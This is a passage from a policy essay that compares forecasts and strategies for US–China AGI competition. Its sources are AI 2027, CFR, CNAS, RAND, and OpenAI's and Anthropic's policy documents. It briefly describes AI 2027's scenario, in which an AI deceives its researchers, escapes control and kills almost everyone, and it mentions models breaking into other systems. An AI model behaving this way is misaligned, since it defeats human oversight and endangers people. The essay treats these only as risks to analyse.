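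Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a more specific proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it could survive whatever course AGI took, without trying to win the race or slow it. They draw on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country confident that it could survive coming second has less reason to race or to attack a leader. In the game model, the strategy raises *B*. The strategy fits deep uncertainty better than a plan to win, but it protects less against an AI that escapes control than against a hostile state.

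Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, keeps the language of racing but changes what it means to win. Jackson describes five contests, over developing AGI, using AI militarily, adopting it in the economy, influencing the world's AI systems and avoiding disaster. The overall winner is the country with the largest benefits after subtracting the damage from accidents and misuse. A latecomer that manages those risks well could therefore overtake a reckless leader. Avoiding disaster doesn't fit well as a contest, though, because countries that share its consequences can only avoid it together.

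Jackson tests the case for resilience in four futures with different levels of harm, but assumes in all of them that advanced AI brings large benefits. Unlike a crash programme to build AGI, resilience measures would probably still be useful if AI disappointed, because backup systems for power and communications also help against storms and ordinary hackers.

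## Forecasts of superpower competition: AI 2027, the Council on Foreign Relations and CNAS

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a race to superintelligence. In 2026 Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) wrote a short essay on AI and the balance of power. That same year Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote a report on how AGI could affect American and Chinese power.

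Their advice differs widely. Kokotajlo's team wants an international slowdown, Segal wants the United States to keep leading, and Stokes wants officials to study how they could stop China from reaching AGI first, by military force if necessary.

### One story with two endings

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. China steals one of its best models and stays close behind. In the autumn of 2027, researchers find signs that the newest system is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using it. In the race ending, they keep using it because they fear China, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, they stop, build a system that people can monitor, and still end up ahead of China.

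Neither ending of AI 2027 is happy. The authors told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that nobody controls the AIs in the race ending, and that people find this out only after putting them in charge of everything. In the slowdown ending, the committee controls the AIs, which leaves a few chief executives and the president with enormous power.

The authors called the story their "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures". Kokotajlo introduced it with the words "We are highly uncertain, of course". They later clarified in a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In an invented example, AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80 per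 cent chance that AGI does not arrive then, and the median year is 2030, when the cumulative chance first passes 50 per cent.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the story, and put his own estimate at around 2030, with lots of uncertainty. The team's next forecast, at the end of that year, put superintelligence at about 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) presented the revision as giving humanity more time. That extra time may be short, since Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's 2026 work, describe superintelligence arriving "in the next few years" if governments do nothing.

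All these revisions concern the date. If everything happened three or seven years later, the scenario would still include a race, a Chinese theft and a lead worth fighting over.

### How a scenario becomes a forecast

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although a break with an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

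*AI 2027* has hundreds of such details. Each makes the story easier to believe and less likely to come true exactly as written. The report allows for this, expressing only the hope that the story will "rhyme with reality", but readers have no simple way to tell which parts are supposed to rhyme. The theft of the model might be essential to the forecast or just a way to bring China into the plot.

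Reviewers disagreed about what kind of document AI 2027 was. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, offers two readings, as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction meant to persuade readers of its authors' beliefs, and recommends both. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, an institute that has long warned about superintelligence, calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other ending.

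The second ending adds limited variety because both endings share everything up to the committee's decision, including fast automated research and a China determined to keep up. CFG's futures include a plateau, but readers cannot use *AI 2027* alone to test how a policy would perform in one.

*AI 2027* can be defended on the grounds that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and that a vague forecast hides its assumptions. A critic can go through *AI 2027* month by month and say where it goes wrong, as it invited people to do. The dates also made it obvious when events fell behind the story. Kokotajlo's earlier forecasting gives the method some support too. In 2021 he wrote a similar account of the years to 2026, which Inference Magazine calls "shockingly accurate". That record supports his judgement about AI capabilities more than about what Beijing will do.

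### How a forecast becomes advice

*AI 2027* says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, it says that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but "We emphatically are not doing this".

There is no reason to doubt them. Still, a reader can understand AI 2027 correctly and conclude that America should race. If China will race whatever America does, holding back means losing. If AGI is two years away, a treaty will come too late, and racing also looks better in RAND's game model when AGI is near. A reader who takes both points from the story and doubts that AI will turn on its makers has a case for speeding up.

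In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the American government concentrates the country's computing power in OpenBrain, which can then pause for safety work without falling behind China. Readers may conclude that America needs the biggest lead it can get, so that it has time to pause when a warning comes. This is probably the best safety argument for racing, but it works only if the leader notices the warning and stops. In the race ending, OpenBrain has the same lead and gets the same warning but doesn't stop.

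Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He feared that Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese-run AI. In *AI 2027*, a committee rejects a pause for the same reason, with fatal results. Vance very likely held this view before he read the story, so the interview is poor evidence that *AI 2027* made anyone more inclined to race. It does show that he still held the view after reading the story's warning.

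When a commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety, Gyges replied that a person can leave a company over one serious disagreement and still share most of its assumptions. Whether or not that is fair to Kokotajlo, leading laboratories have an interest in the belief that AGI is close and that the first to build it will matter enormously. Outsiders should want evidence for that belief from sources other than people who learned it at those laboratories.

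### The deal the team wanted

The team gave its own advice in a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), spread the technology's power widely and keep their choices reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the team's call for a deal between all major powers "to avoid a dangerous race to superintelligence", with several companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely". The team thinks more time would also reduce job losses and give governments a chance to make policy.

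AI 2027, the best-known story about an AI race, was followed by a plan from the same team that recommends against racing. The plan would also work fairly well in futures unlike the one AI 2027 describes. If AI progress stalls, the ban on intelligence explosions would have no effect, and the loss would mainly be the cost of inspections. If China never wanted to race, it should be easier to persuade. The loss would be largest if AI turns out to be easy to control, because the deal would then have delayed cures and other benefits by a decade or more. Rodriguez and Cox reply in part that growth would still be extraordinarily fast under the plan.

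Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check what they are doing. This would make secret projects harder to run and shrink any lead, which would remove much of the reason to race. But cheating would still be a hard problem, because the same openness would give a government that broke the deal most of what it needed to catch up. The plan therefore depends on verification working, and a vivid story in which it works can mislead readers just as a vivid story about a race can.

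Marsh's guest post on the team's blog, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, suggests a better use for scenarios. He writes that some proposals look good at first but fail "scenario scrutiny", which means tracing their effects through a concrete future. He finds near-term policy confusing and is prepared to make only two recommendations. A single plausible scenario can reveal a fault that a proposal's supporters need to fix, but it can't show that the proposal would work in others.

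### Segal's step from doubt to a lead

Segal begins *The AI Balance of Power* by saying that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if AI models keep improving as they grow, as many lab leaders expect. But he cautions that it "is not a given" and that "estimating how and when new capabilities will emerge is difficult". He ends by advising American policymakers to build strong relations with AI companies and keep a regulatory environment that supports innovation. If they do, he writes, the United States will probably continue to lead the world in AI.

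His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can say with confidence how AI will develop, or who will hold the power it brings.
2. The leading laboratories build the models and understand them better than regulators do, so the government needs them as partners.
3. China's Communist Party directs its technology companies towards national goals, and the stability of that relationship gives China an advantage.
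4. Washington has no such stable relationship. In a dispute over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk while still using its Claude model in operations in Iran.
5. So the United States should work closely with the companies and avoid regulation that would slow them down.

The first two claims are a good argument for close ties, because officials who know little about a fast-changing technology should talk to the people building it, whatever happens next. But neither is a reason to want a lead. Segal's case for a lead depends on the unstated premise that an American lead is worth having however AI develops, and worth more than any control the government gives up to keep it.

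Parts of Segal's own essay count against it. He warns that laboratories with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, gain political influence or "fashion new and exotic weapons to seize power". A company would then hold the lead, and the American government might be among the losers. Companies already have far more to spend: American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal also fears that governments may be "unprepared by dramatic breakthroughs", and one natural response is to require companies to report them.

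The two halves of his advice do differently across the futures that he treats as possible, with a loss of control added:

| Future | Close ties with the laboratories | Regulation that favours innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Officials hear early that it has slowed | Helps businesses adopt AI, at little risk |
| Rapid progress, with companies and state in balance | Very useful to both | Probably extends the American lead |
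| A laboratory reaches superintelligence and abuses it | Some warning, unless officials have grown dependent on the company | The state may lack the powers it needs |
| An AI escapes its makers' control | Faster help from the people who built it | Fewer checks beforehand |

Close ties are a robust, or nearly robust, recommendation. The regulatory advice is a bet on competitiveness that would help in the first two futures but could do harm in the others. Segal does not define regulation that supports innovation, and the extent of the harm depends on what he means by it.

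Segal is also more cautious about the technology than about who controls it in China. He sees "little question" that the Party is in command of Chinese AI, though he allows that companies and the state do not always want the same things. Even if the Party is in command, that does not establish what it is directing companies to do, and Brookings finds Chinese developers competing on different terms from American ones. Segal also does not name a development that would change his advice.

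The race framing is stronger in the summary attached to Segal's page on the Council's website than in the essay itself. Segal writes of competition and never uses the word "race", but the summary begins "The AI race is currently a contest between the United States and China". It then explains how to maintain the American lead and omits his doubts about superintelligence, so people who see only the summary, in a search result for example, read the recommendation without learning how uncertain he is.

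Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, show how he could have filled the gap. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, so this is an insider's critique. He and Tal Feldman observe that arguments about AI often rest on hidden assumptions, and they plan for several futures that differ in how hard it is to catch up with the leader and whether China is racing. A strategist who works this way has to say in which futures a lead matters. CFG's scoring also left out their point that whether China races depends partly on how it judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up, and that American export controls affect that difficulty.

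Segal's essay does not state or defend its premise about the lead, though a single sentence could have done both. Several points still make his advice more reasonable. The essay is very short, and it belongs to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of American Strategy* (2026), a collection intended to start a conversation. The Council itself takes no position on policy. Segal also wants more than for the state to leave companies alone, since he asks for a "productive and predictable balance of power" between them. His example of government overreach is an attempt to punish a company in a quarrel over surveillance and weapons, and people who worry about safety might object to that as strongly as people who want to win. His fear that political interference would put off foreign customers also looks sensible, given the European reaction to Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026.

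### Stokes on a Chinese breakthrough

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Stokes offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. He does not take the American lead for granted, since the research group Epoch AI estimates it at only months and he thinks China could make a "surprise technological breakthrough", perhaps through its strength in robotics. He asks the US government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China from reaching AGI first.

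| How the balance could change | What is uncertain | What Stokes proposes |
|---|---|---|
| China pulls ahead unexpectedly | How close it is, and how anyone would know | Agencies should work out now what intelligence they would need before acting |
| America copies or steals Chinese technology | Whether its spies can, since they have not been organised to gather technological secrets for decades | Consider it, on the ground that China has allegedly done the same |
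| America destroys the data centres behind a Chinese AGI | Which sites matter, which weapons would work, and whether a general war would follow | Study strikes, including preventive ones before China has AGI |
| The two governments reach an understanding | Whether talks can produce one: he thought "constructive" talks in September 2026 would be the best case | Keep talking, with modest expectations |

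Stokes asks officials to prepare options and does not advise an attack, but a preventive strike is still the most extreme competitiveness bet in any of these documents. It would be worthwhile only if China is about to reach AGI, AGI would give it a decisive advantage, the strike works, and any war that follows is less bad than the advantage the strike prevents.

The first condition alone is demanding. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that China is close to AGI. American intelligence raises an alarm in 90 per cent of the cases where China really is close, and in 10 per cent of the cases where it is not. The chance that an alarm is correct is

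(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

Two alarms in three would be false, even with intelligence that is right nine times out of ten. Stokes is right to ask for better intelligence, which would help. But the result depends just as much on the assumed base rate of 5 per cent. Nobody can supply that figure under deep uncertainty, yet a president would be relying on it to decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

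William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called strikes based on how China might use its data centres "the height of recklessness". Karl Mueller's warning in the RAND volume about attacks based on mistaken beliefs also applies here. If being months from AGI makes a country's data centres a fair target, the country that is ahead is most at risk, and Stokes thinks that country is currently the United States. Data centres are already military targets; Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

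Stokes could answer that refusing to think about a crisis does not prevent it. Officials who first consider a strike during a crisis will have only days to decide and nobody who has studied the consequences, and careful study might well persuade them that a strike would fail. He compares the task with early nuclear planning, when officials started from the science of the weapons and worked towards policy. His request for intelligence requirements is the closest these three documents come to a signpost, because it asks officials to say in advance what evidence would justify acting. To suit planning under deep uncertainty, they would also need to say what evidence would show that the threat had passed. Publishing a proposal to plan strikes on China also gives Chinese officials a reason to hide their data centres and work faster, a risk that RAND's backup systems, such as spare power supplies,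 do not carry.

Stokes has also argued for less risky measures. In an article included in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, he and his colleague Daniel Remler urge Trump to discuss military AI with Xi Jinping. They think the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without placing unrealistic limits on innovation. Such an agreement would be useful whether AGI arrived soon, later or never.

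In the CNAS report *Red Lines*, Remler argues that policymakers need to stop thinking in relative terms about an "AI race" and instead measure the absolute danger of Chinese systems, which can threaten American security however far ahead American companies are. This is a good objection to assuming that a lead makes the country safe, but it does not lead him to a gentler policy, since he regards the spread of Chinese models as a serious and growing threat.

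He and Ben Hayum describe how Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models and use the output to train their own, a practice called adversarial distillation. According to CNAS, this lets the developers improve at a speed and scale that would otherwise be impossible. If so, rivals get part of whatever American companies gain by moving faster, and money spent on detecting and blocking such access may protect a lead better than money spent on extending it.

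## OpenAI: a paper on uncertainty beside the company's policy requests

Segal wanted American officials to work closely with the leading laboratories because the laboratories understand the models best. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written by four authors at OpenAI and published in February 2026, describes how little anyone knew about how the models would affect relations between countries. It reports that "deep technical uncertainty" was a central theme of interviews with national security leaders, and it recommends research to reduce that uncertainty. During the previous year, OpenAI had asked the American government for measures that make most sense if some of the paper's open questions already have answers.

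### What the interviews found

Pruet and colleagues thank 18 people for speaking with them, including former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Nobody they spoke to was confident that they could predict the future or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

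The authors are more certain about the technology than this suggests. They think that trends in performance, investment and computing costs "point to predictable improvements". They consider it unknown when AI will reach the thresholds that matter to armed forces and governments, and what will happen then. They don't forecast dates, and they argue that it matters little whether much more capable AI is two or ten years away, because security institutions take even longer to change.

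### Three pathways

The first pathway is deterrence, and the key unknown is how much AI will speed up or disrupt science that matters to armed forces. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. Researchers would then make a century's progress by 2040, when the last of twelve new American missile submarines enters service. That submarine would immediately face sensors fifty years more advanced than its planners expected it to face at the end of its service life. But experts disagree even about whether AI will help science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, while the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan warn that better predictions could let scientists keep flawed theories for longer.

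The second pathway is national resources. Pruet and colleagues ask how differences in computing capacity affect differences in power, for example whether a country with ten times its rival's AI computing would make discoveries decisively faster. If the important thresholds require far more computing than anyone has bought so far, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, but if they require very little, small groups might develop dangerous military capabilities. The authors also warn that a country could "invest too much in the wrong path" and lose power to countries that had spent more wisely on AI or on something else.

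The third pathway is a country's understanding of its rivals, which depends partly on whether AI shortens the time that secrets last. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, a way to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it private for years until outsiders found it independently. AI might likewise rediscover weapons physics without any theft. But it could also make discoveries inside a small data centre that foreigners have almost no way to observe. Countries might therefore find it harder to keep their own secrets and to learn their rivals' new ones, which would be a problem for the verification schemes that RAND and CFG favour.

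### The two-nation example

To show why the relationship between computing and power matters, the authors imagine two nations. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or join an agreement that keeps the two roughly equal. The other is permanently behind and can either wait or attack the leader's AI capability before it grows.

If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the trailing nation has little reason to attack, because it would suffer by attacking and could live with the result of waiting. If the benefits arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may be worse for the trailing nation than a war, so an attack becomes more tempting. The paper also mentions an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few areas such as cybersecurity, but does not work out the incentives in that case.

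The paper does give a reason why abrupt change is plausible. A modest gain in planning can produce a jump in military options. Some military plans contain traps, moves that look good until someone thinks far enough ahead. Suppose a trap is visible only to a planner who looks ten decisions ahead. A country whose AI improves from looking nine decisions ahead to eleven can suddenly see the trap and set similar ones for a rival still at nine.

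In reality, the trailing nation would not know which case it was in. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting costs it 10 points if AI's benefits arrive gradually and 100 if they arrive abruptly, and that an attack always works but costs 30. Let *u* be the chance it gives to abrupt change. Attacking is better when

10 × (1 − *u*) + 100 × *u* > 30

which is true once *u* exceeds about 22 per cent. The trailing nation could think gradual change three times as likely as abrupt change and still attack.

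Now suppose the leader agrees to stay roughly equal, which reduces the loss from waiting to 5 points in the gradual case and 40 in the abrupt one. Attacking then makes sense only if *u* exceeds about 71 per cent, so the leader is much safer after giving up part of its lead.

Pruet and colleagues do not take this step. They write that in either case the leader has a reason to "safely preserve that lead", because AI is useful even without a military motive. That is true, but they count only the benefits of leading. In their own example, a lead is most dangerous to hold in the abrupt case, where it is also most valuable. They give the leader the option of an agreement but do not consider when it should accept one. They may mean "safely" to cover the danger, but a government would need to know how much of the lead it could safely keep.

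The example also assumes that the trailing nation cannot catch up, although the authors note elsewhere that many groups are "not far behind" the frontier. A country that expects to catch up in a year has less reason to start a war.

### Where rivalry enters a paper about research

The paper's main recommendation is a large, coordinated research effort by AI companies, universities and governments. This is close to robust, because knowing more would help whether AI stalled or took off. The paper does not recommend that any government race, and its authors question the value of a lead in computing, which the White House plan took for granted.

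In the two-nation example, research could prompt an attack. If a study persuaded the trailing nation to raise *u* from 15 to 40 per cent, an attack that had looked foolish would look sensible. Research also takes time. The authors warn that uncertainty may have created "a period of false stability", in which governments put off costly changes because nobody can prove they are needed. But the authors propose no way to choose among those changes before the results come in, the kind of decision for which RAND's analysts developed their methods.

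Rivalry appears mainly in what the paper proposes to study and measure. Its summary lists twelve technical questions on matters such as computing, secrecy and the speed of military decisions, but none on whether people will be able to control the AI. The paper explains that it focuses on relations between nations because AI companies already give much attention to alignment and safety. But control affects those relations too. In the two-nation example, if the leading nation lost control of its AI, it would have no advantage to defend, and both nations might be in danger. An AI company is also better placed to study control than to study the balance of power.

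The authors suggest two measures for governments to track:

- *National Inference Compute* is the sustained rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality.
- *Compute Mobilization Latency* is the time between a government's decision to use the country's computers for a national purpose and the moment when that capacity is available.

Officials who receive regular figures for both will probably compare them with China's and want to improve them. The figures could also calm a rivalry. Two governments that wanted to limit AI would first have to count computing power, and a government that knew its rival needed a year to mobilise would be under less pressure to act at once. The authors observe that a nation's belief that it has time to respond can be stabilising. Still, they could as easily have proposed measuring how fast a government can switch off dangerous systems, which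 would be useful if control fails.

The plainest race framing in the paper comes from an interviewee, Pat Fitch of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who says in a quotation set apart from the main text, "The most important thing is to get there first". Fitch imagines a country that quietly uses AI to build fusion power or a $500 electric car and comes to "own the economy of the world". The paper neither endorses nor challenges the remark. All 18 people thanked in the paper have worked for American institutions, so no one in it describes how such a remark might sound in Beijing.

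### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI answered the White House's request for ideas for what became the AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He counted 781 proposed state AI bills and asked for a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government that would protect companies from state rules on frontier models. He also wanted export controls, public support for data centres, and the freedom to train models on copyrighted material.

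Some of OpenAI's requests would be useful without a race, including training for electricians and faster approval of software for government offices. The copyright argument depends entirely on the race. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers can use any data and American companies cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over".

His own figures make that doubtful. He stated that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds a step of the same size. A rival with a tenth of America's resources would then be one step behind. He also stated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so that rival could afford today's American level about a year later. This looks like the gradual case in the two-nation example. One of Lehane's claims supports the opposite conclusion. He believed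 that the value of each extra step grows "super-exponential[ly]". If he is right, one step might be worth more than all the earlier ones together. He offered no evidence for this, although the importance of a narrow lead depends on it.

The submission professes very little uncertainty. Lehane called the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources behind it, "incredibly precise", and saw "no reason" why progress would stop soon. The submission is therefore internally consistent, like the White House plan, whether or not its account of China is right.

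The company continued to use race framing for the rest of the year. In an August letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) asked how America could have won the Space Race if state rules had impeded work on transistors. In October, OpenAI (2025) asked the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year and close an "electron gap" with China.

That last request is the hardest to reconcile with the security paper, which appeared about three months later. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether computing capability will become "a decisive resource for national power", and warn about spending too much on the wrong path. To justify an electricity programme on that scale as a way to keep up with China, OpenAI has to assume that it will. OpenAI could reply that a country can always use more electricity. That would justify a good deal of building, but the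 right amount would depend on domestic demand rather than on what China has built.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2026

By 2026 the company was making very different requests. In May, Lehane suggested a global body led by the United States, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could include China, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and called for international standards on when AI development should stop.

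| | Lehane, March 2025 | Pruet and colleagues, February 2026 | Lehane, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Perhaps the only country besides America able to reach the most demanding thresholds | Not named |
| Regulation | A "purely voluntary" partnership, with protection from state laws | No rules proposed | "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" |
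| Uncertainty | Scaling laws are "incredibly precise" | "deep technical uncertainty" | A promise to act with "humility, and a willingness to adapt" |
| Slowing down | Not discussed | Not discussed, apart from an agreement to preserve rough parity | Shared standards for when development should "slow or stop" |

The September proposals do well in futures where control fails. Lehane wants companies to watch their models for misaligned behaviour and to notify organisations whose systems a model has broken into. He says OpenAI will slow or stop work on a system it cannot make safe enough, and he does not make this depend on what rivals do. The company did shelve one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. He does not explain what the United States should do if a Chinese laboratory carried on regardless. He also leaves governments to define the safety standards that would trigger a halt, which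 could serve as signposts once defined.

Competition is still a theme in these documents. Lehane writes of how to "win the AI era", but argues that technical superiority will achieve little if people do not trust AI enough to use it. He therefore treats safeguards as a condition of "lasting American leadership". This is a much safer idea of winning than the one in the 2025 submission, because a country can pursue it without hurrying.

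The requests are also less strict than the word "mandatory" suggests. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported requiring government evaluations of the most capable models, but also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks once a national framework existed. The company published a fuller blueprint for that framework the same day. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint's government evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

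In 2026, OpenAI has expressed uncertainty mostly about how AI will change society, not about how far the technology will go. In an April paper on industrial policy, the company wrote that "No one knows exactly how this transition will unfold", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Calls for New Industrial Policy as Superintelligence Era Approaches*. The company's web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), begins its case with "As we move toward superintelligence".

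### Evidence or audience

Lehane attributes the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities, which he says is why OpenAI now supports some California bills it had not endorsed before. The June agenda lists adaptability among the company's principles, and a company that faces a "very unpredictable future" should change its requests as it learns.

The political audience changed as well. In March 2025, just after Trump took office, Axios (2025) wrote that leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promising growth and victory over China. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a campaign for the weeks after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats were likely to do well. The campaign would include "speed limits" for the most powerful AI and a push for the United States to shape global standards. Lehane told them that a company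 can "chase the moment" or try to inform it with ideas.

The timing gives his account some support. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules two months before the election, while Republicans still controlled Congress and the US president was hostile to regulation. But everyone in Washington knew the election was coming. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) also pointed out that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that opposed state AI laws while the company endorsed some of them. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from evidence.

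### Different teams with different jobs

An innocent explanation for the gap between the security paper and the 2025 requests is that different people wrote them for different purposes. The researchers were describing what nobody knows, while the requests answered a government call for proposals. The White House had framed that call around American dominance, so it would have ignored a company that replied with a list of open questions. Lehane is not an author of the security paper, and its authors are not responsible for his requests.

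However, the company's Global Affairs newsletter promoted the paper in an issue titled *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, a reference to co-author Josh Achiam's new role. In that issue, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, called the uncertainty "itself a source of strategic risk". So by early 2026, the people who handle OpenAI's dealings with governments knew of the paper and agreed with its main point.

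Whether anyone intended the mismatch matters little to a government that receives both kinds of document. Officials rely on OpenAI for technical knowledge, and they will plan power stations and export rules differently if they believe that computing decides national power than if they believe that nobody knows whether it does. A request that omits the company's own doubts makes a bet on computing look safer than its researchers think it is. The energy section of the June 2026 agenda mentions neither China nor the electron gap, so officials have to guess whether OpenAI has changed its mind about the 100 gigawatts or has only stopped giving its reason for them.

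Officials could use the paper to question the requests. They could ask OpenAI which answer to the computing question it assumed when setting its electricity target, how much of the target it would still want if the answer were no, and what research result would lead it to ask for less.

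## Anthropic: from a portfolio of scenarios to a lead over China and a call to slow down

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, published a plan for dealing with uncertainty in 2023, three years before OpenAI's security paper. It described three scenarios for how difficult AI safety might be and planned research for each. In February 2026 it withdrew a promise to pause unilaterally, and in May it urged Washington to secure a one-to-two-year lead over China. That September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

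### Three levels of difficulty

Anthropic set out the plan in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It expected rapid progress, but allowed that progress might stall, that its whole picture "may be completely wrongheaded", and that its own work might have biased its views. It was least willing to guess how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, where it thought "a wide range of scenarios are plausible" and divided the range into three.

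| Case | How hard safety is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely enough | Speed up useful AI, and help policymakers with misuse, job losses and shifts in power between countries |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, then find and spread safer ways to train AI |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods fail, and sound the alarm so that others stop too |

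Anthropic wanted to produce better safety techniques and better ways of measuring how safe a system is. Both are useful in every scenario. If safety is easy, measurements can confirm it. If safety is impossible, repeated failures of the techniques are a warning, and measurements can convince outsiders. Anthropic called this a "portfolio approach", and it is close to what RAND's analysts mean by a robust strategy.

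They also say that signs of the pessimistic case might be "sudden and hard to spot", and that the company should therefore act as though it may be in that case until it has enough evidence that it is not.

Anthropic tested its research plans against the three cases more thoroughly than its own place in the industry. It argued that safety researchers need the largest models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only at that scale. It recognized that this could speed up dangerous technology, and said it had at first kept Claude for research and released it once the gap with public models had narrowed. But in the pessimistic case, Anthropic's job would be to argue against building its own product, which is hard for a company that has to sell its models to pay for the next ones.

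The 2023 paper describes races only as a hazard, warning that rapid progress "may trigger competitive races" in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy AI.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to capabilities. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stricter protections in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains that the company would pause if it could not provide those protections in time.

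Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains that promise. The company reasons that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore promises only what it can achieve alone, and lists stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

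This resembles RAND's model of the race, where the best reply to a rival that accelerates is to accelerate too. For companies, that reply is best only if one more developer at the frontier adds little danger. The reasoning also leaves out how a pause might change other people's decisions. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal and could have prompted collective action, though they had always doubted it would happen.

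Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published the same day. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models arrived before such studies ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as its 2023 rule required. But it found that ambiguous results made it hard to persuade others to act while governments were putting competitiveness first.

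An appendix on competitors describes three situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every close competitor has strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try hard to match it but will not necessarily delay.

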